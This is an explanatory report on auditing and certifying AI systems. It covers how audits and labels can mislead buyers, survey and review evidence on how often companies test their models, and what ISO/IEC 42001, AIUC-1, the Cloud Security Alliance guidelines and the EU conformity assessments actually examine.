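A later experiment suggests that words can affect trust without conveying any information about quality. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and asked them about AI in cars. Compared with "reliable", the word "trustworthy" did not significantly change their judgements of three specific scenarios, but it did make the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent. The study did not involve an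 audit, so it can't show what a certificate would do. But a company might get part of the benefit of seeming trustworthy from the word alone.

People who know more about AI also have doubts about labels. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), some participants worried that technical measures on a label would overwhelm ordinary users or fail to interest them. Participants also disagreed about whether companies should certify themselves. One wanted a central authority so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label".

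### Two ways an audit can mislead

Accountants have long known that readers expect more from an audit than it delivers, and they call the difference the expectations gap. A clean opinion on a company's accounts gives reasonable assurance that they contain no material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud large enough to affect investors' decisions. Many people take it as a sign that the company is healthy, although it does not guarantee that the auditor has caught every fraud or that the business is well run. KPMG approved the accounts of Carillion, a British construction and outsourcing company, in March 2017, and Carillion collapsed the following January.

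Readers' misunderstanding is only one reason audits fall short of public expectations. In 1993 the accounting researcher Brenda Porter divided this gap into three parts: the public may expect something that no audit could reasonably provide, the standards may require too little, or the auditor may do poor work. In 2023 Britain's accounting regulator fined KPMG £21 million for poor work on its Carillion audits, which better explanations of what an audit means would not have fixed.

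All three problems can occur with AI. A job applicant might wrongly assume that a New York bias audit also covers privacy. The city's standards were loose enough to allow an audit based on random test scores. And a tester may miss a fault, as SoftServe would have done if it had looked only at the final recommendations. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* calls for people to get better at interpreting test results and their limits, which would help mainly with the first problem.

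A company can also use a narrow audit as publicity. In 2019 the German payments company Wirecard hired KPMG to investigate press reports of false accounting. On 22 April 2020 Wirecard announced as good news that KPMG had found no evidence of manipulation. But KPMG reported six days later that it had been unable to confirm that a large part of the company's reported revenue existed. Two months later Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash probably didn't exist.

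In January 2021 HireVue, which sells tools for assessing job candidates, publicised an outside audit as showing that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution objected that the audit covered only one narrow use. It had not examined the features that most worried HireVue's critics, such as the analysis of candidates' faces, and an applicant who saw only the announcement could not have known this.

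Such publicity could also make it harder to hold a company responsible. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A company that has caused harm might point to its audit as proof that it took reasonable care, even if the audit didn't cover the fault that caused the harm.

### Saying what was tested, and until when

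Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to follow the same structure, setting out the audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. This would make it easier to see what an auditor had left out. Boards, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full version, and the public would get a summary or a redacted copy. The auditor, rather than the company, should have the final say over the summary's wording.

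Singapore's accreditation scheme for AI testers comes with a notice that states its limits plainly. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* says that an assessment covers only a defined set of risks at the time of testing, not later changes. Accreditation lasts 12 months and does not guarantee that a system is safe. But the same page says that end users will have greater confidence in AI that accredited firms have tested. A company whose chatbot did badly in testing could still truthfully say that an accredited firm had tested it, and few customers would read the notice.

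Grades might be harder to misuse than a pass. Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance* describes a method that scores a product separately, on a five-level scale, for each quality that matters in its intended use. A hospital could see that a tool scored well for accuracy and poorly for security. But averaging the scores would hide this difference, and a developer would be tempted to advertise only the highest score.

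A test's limits are best stated in the claim that customers see. A hospital's AI supplier might say, "This model was tested in March for errors in colonoscopy summaries, but not for privacy. The results are valid until the model changes." Companies are unlikely to adopt such wording unless a large buyer or a regulator insists, because "independently audited" is more attractive in an advertisement.

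Expiry conditions matter most for tests done early in development, because those tests can't cover later versions of the model. An early test may keep a fault from reaching customers, which is valuable even if they never hear of it. But customers' confidence in the product they buy is warranted only if somebody also tests the final version, or shows that no change since the early test could have affected the result.

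## How widely companies audit their models

Nobody knows what share of companies audit their AI models, because few have to report it and surveys define testing differently. The best evidence comes from studies of the people who do this work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 such studies, published between 2019 and August 2025. "Responsible AI" is the industry's umbrella term for work on fairness, privacy, safety, transparency and similar concerns.

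The nine reviewers started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases for more, and followed citations until they found nothing new. A paper qualified if it was peer-reviewed and collected evidence from people who work on AI in industry, for example through interviews, surveys or workshops. Five of the reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had written papers of this kind.

### From improvised checks to regular testing

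Many participants in the early studies had never tested a model for fairness. Those who had tested one usually did so after a public incident or because one employee pushed for it. Some developers came across biases by chance. In one study, some employers told their staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful biases.

Studies published after 2023 describe established procedures more often than earlier ones do. Some companies have their own testing pipelines, and some developers routinely test for fairness, especially where their employer helps them learn the tools. Several recent studies also describe teams starting earlier, examining the training data and asking which groups the model might disadvantage while they are still deciding what it should do, when changing course is easiest.

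Documentation has also improved. Before 2023, teams often kept no record of why they had chosen a variable or a measure of success, so colleagues later struggled to explain the results. More teams now use model cards and datasheets, and some keep databases of failures that users report. At some companies, good documentation counts towards an employee's performance targets. But standards still differ between teams, it is often unclear who is responsible, and frequent updates make the records hard to maintain.

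Part of this progress may reflect whom the researchers interviewed. For one of the recent studies that found testing pipelines, they interviewed specialists in AI fairness, who are the most likely to have them. A study by Vaast avoids this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. The practitioners thought people around them had come to take AI ethics more seriously, but this is evidence about attitudes rather than about how many models anyone tested.

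Regulation does not always produce steady testing either. Deng and colleagues cite a few studies of finance, human resources and health care in which organisations formally required fairness testing but rarely provided the support or expertise to do it. US lenders' dedicated fair-lending teams are an exception, perhaps because government examiners check their work.

### Shortages of training, authority and suitable tools

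More than 120 of the 161 papers report that staff lack the knowledge or training to do this work well, even when it is their job. In one study, participants tried to remove bias by deleting sex from the data, although other variables can reveal it. In another, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. A badly biased model may do well on one measure out of ten, so an auditor given a single good score should ask what else the team measured.

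Privacy came first in all four surveys that asked practitioners to rank their concerns. But a 2023 study found that practitioners often lacked a basic understanding of differential privacy, so they could not choose suitable protection for their data.

Over 120 papers also say that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other development work. The staff who test models often have to fit into a schedule and budget set by the product team, which leaves time only for superficial checks. Many don't have time to find a problem serious enough to justify blocking a product, which is a more basic limit than the lack of a veto that auditors at Google or a bank may face. Managers tend to resist testing that would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups have the most trouble, because they are short of money and rarely have anyone whose main job is testing.

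Third, companies lack tools that fit their products. More than 100 papers criticize guidance as too abstract to apply. Most fairness toolkits check a finished model's predictions, so they give little help with collecting and labelling data. They also work better for models that sort people into categories than for chatbots, whose answers can go wrong in far more ways. Only 19 of the papers propose something designed for a particular use, industry or stage of development.

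Testing for bias is also harder when a company builds its product on another company's model. The company that trained the model may know nothing about the product's users, and the company selling the product cannot inspect the training data. Either company may therefore need information that only the other has.

### Limits of the interview evidence

Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with 27 participants on average. Only three studies observed practitioners at work, and only two ran controlled experiments. Researchers can learn from interviews how a team tests its models and why it stopped, but they cannot estimate how common testing is from a few dozen volunteers. People who agree to discuss responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do.

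Most participants in the reviewed papers worked in the United States or Europe, and only nine papers included anyone from Asia. The share of papers with US participants is unclear, because the review gives it as about 80% in one place and 38% in another. Boufaied and colleagues interviewed people in a wider range of countries, some of whom at first confused fairness with accuracy.

The August 2025 cut-off matters because AI products have changed a lot since. Most of the papers deal with older predictive models, and Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings apply to generative AI. They focus on fairness testing, explaining models' outputs and documentation, because researchers have studied these tasks the most. The review therefore has much less information on how often companies test for data poisoning or prompt injection.

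### What auditors examine, and who hires them

For *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024) interviewed 34 people at 23 organisations in seven countries. Eighteen of the organisations audited other companies, and the other five audited their own work. The auditors' clients were often in heavily regulated industries such as finance, insurance and health care.

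Most interviewees said that companies sought audits because of regulation, and reputation was the next most common reason. Interviewees mentioned the EU's AI Act more than any other law, although it was still a draft. Some clients came only after a public outcry. One auditor in Singapore said that companies that start auditing out of fear soon realise they also don't want to use models that are "just not good".

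The auditors mainly did governance audits, which examine how a company develops and oversees many AI systems, and algorithmic audits, which examine the data, performance and results of one or a few models. They spent much of their effort identifying risks and checking models, most often with tests for disparate impact and other forms of unfairness. They focused mostly on bias, privacy and explainability. Auditors talked mainly to technical staff, managers and compliance teams, and rarely to members of the public the models might affect.

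The auditors' overall process was similar to Google's SMACTR procedure, from scoping to reflection, but they did not produce a consistent set of documents. This is the best evidence so far that companies' audits resemble SMACTR, but it does not show that anyone adopted the procedure, because financial audits follow much the same sequence.

Nearly every audit ended in a technical report, almost always for the client alone. One auditor suggested that a client could edit its internal report into a public version, which would let the client leave out the worst findings. Since so few reports are published, counting them would badly underestimate how many audits take place.

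Some of this work was closer to consulting. Several auditors built models for their clients to improve accuracy or reduce bias, and outside auditors often hoped for further work from the same client. An auditor who returns a year later may have to judge a model they helped build. Many interviewees said they might not be doing "true" auditing, and few had a clear way to measure whether an audit had succeeded.

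Auditors' clients were often unprepared. Some had no list of their models and could not say where their data came from or who had made a decision. "Our clients are nowhere near ready to perform audits," said one British auditor. Auditors spent much of their time persuading companies to keep basic records, which is useful but comes before an audit can begin.

These interviews took place between April and August 2022, before ChatGPT came out and New York City began enforcing its law on hiring tools. The Ada Lovelace Institute has since interviewed 17 practitioners and experts about audits under that law, which determines what the auditors examine.

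Research papers can also make audits seem more common than they are. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems, not just their parts, found that over 66% of them were only concepts or proposals. It also found that the audits generally fell short on two conditions that established industries expect: an independent auditor and systematic use of a standard.

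### Surveys of how many companies test

The clearest survey figure on testing before use is for security. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of organisations said they had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. Of all those surveyed, 40% review their tools periodically, 24% assess them once, and about a third had no such process.

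The increase is large enough to suggest a real change, even if some respondents overstated what their organisations do. But the question was about tools that organisations use, many of them built by other companies, so an organisation could truthfully answer yes after sending its supplier a questionnaire. The figure also does not separately measure testing for bias or for leaks of training data.

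In a survey by the analyst firm HFS Research, 73% of respondents had developers or quality-assurance engineers check a sample by hand, and 49% relied on users' feedback and incident reports to reveal problems after release. Only 15% had a distinct approach designed for AI. A company in any of these groups might say that it tests its AI, even if it relies partly on customers to find problems.

According to an EY survey, 72% of technology, media and telecommunications companies conduct independent assessments of how they govern AI. A Thomson Reuters survey of nearly 3,000 companies, however, found that 72% conduct no AI impact assessment and fewer than one in ten conduct an ethical or human rights assessment.

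The gap comes largely from how the researchers collected their data. EY asked senior executives, who may describe their companies favourably, and "independent" could mean another department. EY also sells professional services to such companies. The other figure comes from Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026). Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* explains that this study used public disclosures and some companies' survey responses. A company that assesses its models but doesn't disclose it could therefore count as doing no assessment. Schiff and colleagues' interviews suggest there are many such companies.

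The first figure therefore probably overestimates how many companies assess their AI in some way, and the second probably underestimates it. The true number could still fall outside this range, because the surveys covered different companies. Neither figure shows how many companies audit their models, since a company can assess its governance or the likely impact of a product without testing anything.

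Figures on policies are even less direct evidence of testing. *A view from DC*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the share of businesses without any responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* scores companies' practices on a four-point scale, where 2 means a company is still introducing them and 3 means all the necessary ones are in place. The average rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in a year. The scores come from a survey of business leaders outside China, carried out with the consultancy McKinsey.

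Even developers that test extensively often publish little that outsiders can compare. Stanford HAI looked at seven well-known models from 2025 and nine shared tests of safety, fairness and related qualities. Only one model, Claude Opus 4.5, had published results for more than two of the nine. Most of the developers published scores on shared tests of ability, such as mathematics and coding. Stanford HAI notes that the companies also test for safety internally, so missing results do not mean that a model went untested, but buyers cannot easily compare models without them.

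### Certificates and required assessments

Companies can buy several kinds of examination to show their customers, and European law will require one for some products. Some examinations cover the model itself, but others cover only the company's management.

ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers how a company manages its AI. The certifier's auditors read the company's policies, then check records and interview staff to see whether people follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. The standard calls for a company to assess the effects of its AI and decide how to test it, so the auditors may ask for test records, but they do not normally run the model themselves. The company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, so a buyer should check that it includes the product on sale.

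ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets out what auditors need to know and how they should work when certifying companies against ISO/IEC 42001. This should make certificates from different firms more comparable, but it does not add any test of a model. According to Stanford HAI, 36% of organisations said that ISO/IEC 42001 had influenced their approach to responsible AI. Some of these organisations may not be certified, because a company can use ideas from a standard without seeking certification.

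A newer product, described by Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*, adds technical tests. AICPA (the American accountants' association) and the AI Underwriting Company offer it jointly. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls over matters such as security, with certification to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Testers test the agents directly every quarter. Desai, who runs a firm that sells AI assurance, calls the offering a promising step. It is too new to have shown whether customers of certified companies suffer fewer failures.

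The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, has written instructions for auditing the companies that train models. Most of the steps in Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) concern policies, access controls and records, but one procedure gets closer to the models:

1. Ask the company for a complete list of the models it developed or changed during the period.
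2. Compare the list with the logs of training runs, to find any models missing from it.
3. Choose a representative sample.
4. Confirm that each model in the sample went through adversarial testing, a privacy evaluation and a bias assessment before release.
5. Read the supporting evidence, such as test reports and records of repairs.

The comparison with the logs is valuable because a company might otherwise leave out an untested model. But the auditor mainly confirms that the tests happened and need not repeat them, so a weak test with good paperwork could pass. Under the guidelines, auditors should also look at existing SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 reports. A customer who sees three certificates may therefore assume that three teams examined the company, when much of the evidence comes from one team's work.

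The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a company sells a "high-risk" system, such as many of the tools used for hiring or judging people's creditworthiness. The assessment covers the developer's quality management and technical documents about the system, including its test results. For most of the uses the Act lists, the developer carries out the assessment itself. An outside body must assess some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, and many products that already require outside approval, such as medical devices. That body can demand the training data and, if necessary, the model's parameters. It can also run its own tests if the developer's are inadequate.

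These duties were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026 for most listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. The postponement that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 sets the latest start dates at 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products. A developer must also repeat the assessment after a substantial change to the system.

| Examination | Company's management | The model | Who carries it out |
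|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes | Only through the company's own test records | Outside certifier |
| SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | Yes | Tests of AI agents, repeated quarterly | Outside assessors |
| Cloud Security Alliance guidelines | Yes | Test records for a sample of models | Internal or outside auditor |
| EU conformity assessment | Yes | Technical documents and test results, with new tests in some cases | The developer for most listed uses; otherwise an outside body |

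None of these provides the kind of access that Anthropic and OpenAI now give their outside reviewers. For an ordinary company, the EU assessment could be the most thorough, but a maker of hiring software will usually assess its own product.

### The supply of auditors

If many more companies wanted an independent audit, they might struggle to find an auditor. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published one of the few official estimates of the market in its 2025 roadmap. It counted 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market. In 2024 they contributed about £1.01 billion in gross value added (the value of their output minus the goods and services used to produce it), an average of about £1.9 million per company.

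The count of 524 companies in Britain is not limited to independent auditors. The department uses "assurance" broadly, includes developers' work on their own systems, and says that third-party firms are a relatively small part of the market. A company that sells monitoring software might be counted even if it never gives an opinion on a model.

The roadmap also says that the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removes the barriers to widespread use of AI. That would take growth of about 30% a year for eleven years:

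(18.8 ÷ 1.01)^(1/11) ≈ 1.30

The 2024 figure is an estimate of existing business, while the 2035 figure describes what could happen under favourable conditions. A firm that quotes only the 2035 figure in its advertising is relying on a forecast. The government that published the roadmap has since left office.

The roadmap lists a shortage of skills as one obstacle for independent firms. A good auditor must understand machine learning, the relevant law and how to weigh evidence, and few people have trained in all three. Desai makes a similar point about the largest developers. Technical evaluators know how models behave and fail, while assurance professionals know how to examine a company's controls, and neither group can automatically do the other's job. Hiring both makes an audit more expensive, and Desai warns that smaller developers might not be able to afford one.

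Lack of access to information is another obstacle. Companies are reluctant to show outsiders their data and models, partly to protect trade secrets. A law could require them to open their records, but Schiff and colleagues' interviews suggest this would solve only part of the problem, since some clients could not find the records themselves.

The roadmap also points to the lack of agreed standards for the quality of assurance. The auditors Schiff and colleagues studied had no standard test even for bias. Buyers can now use ISO/IEC 42006 to check a firm that certifies management systems, but not to check how well a firm tests models.
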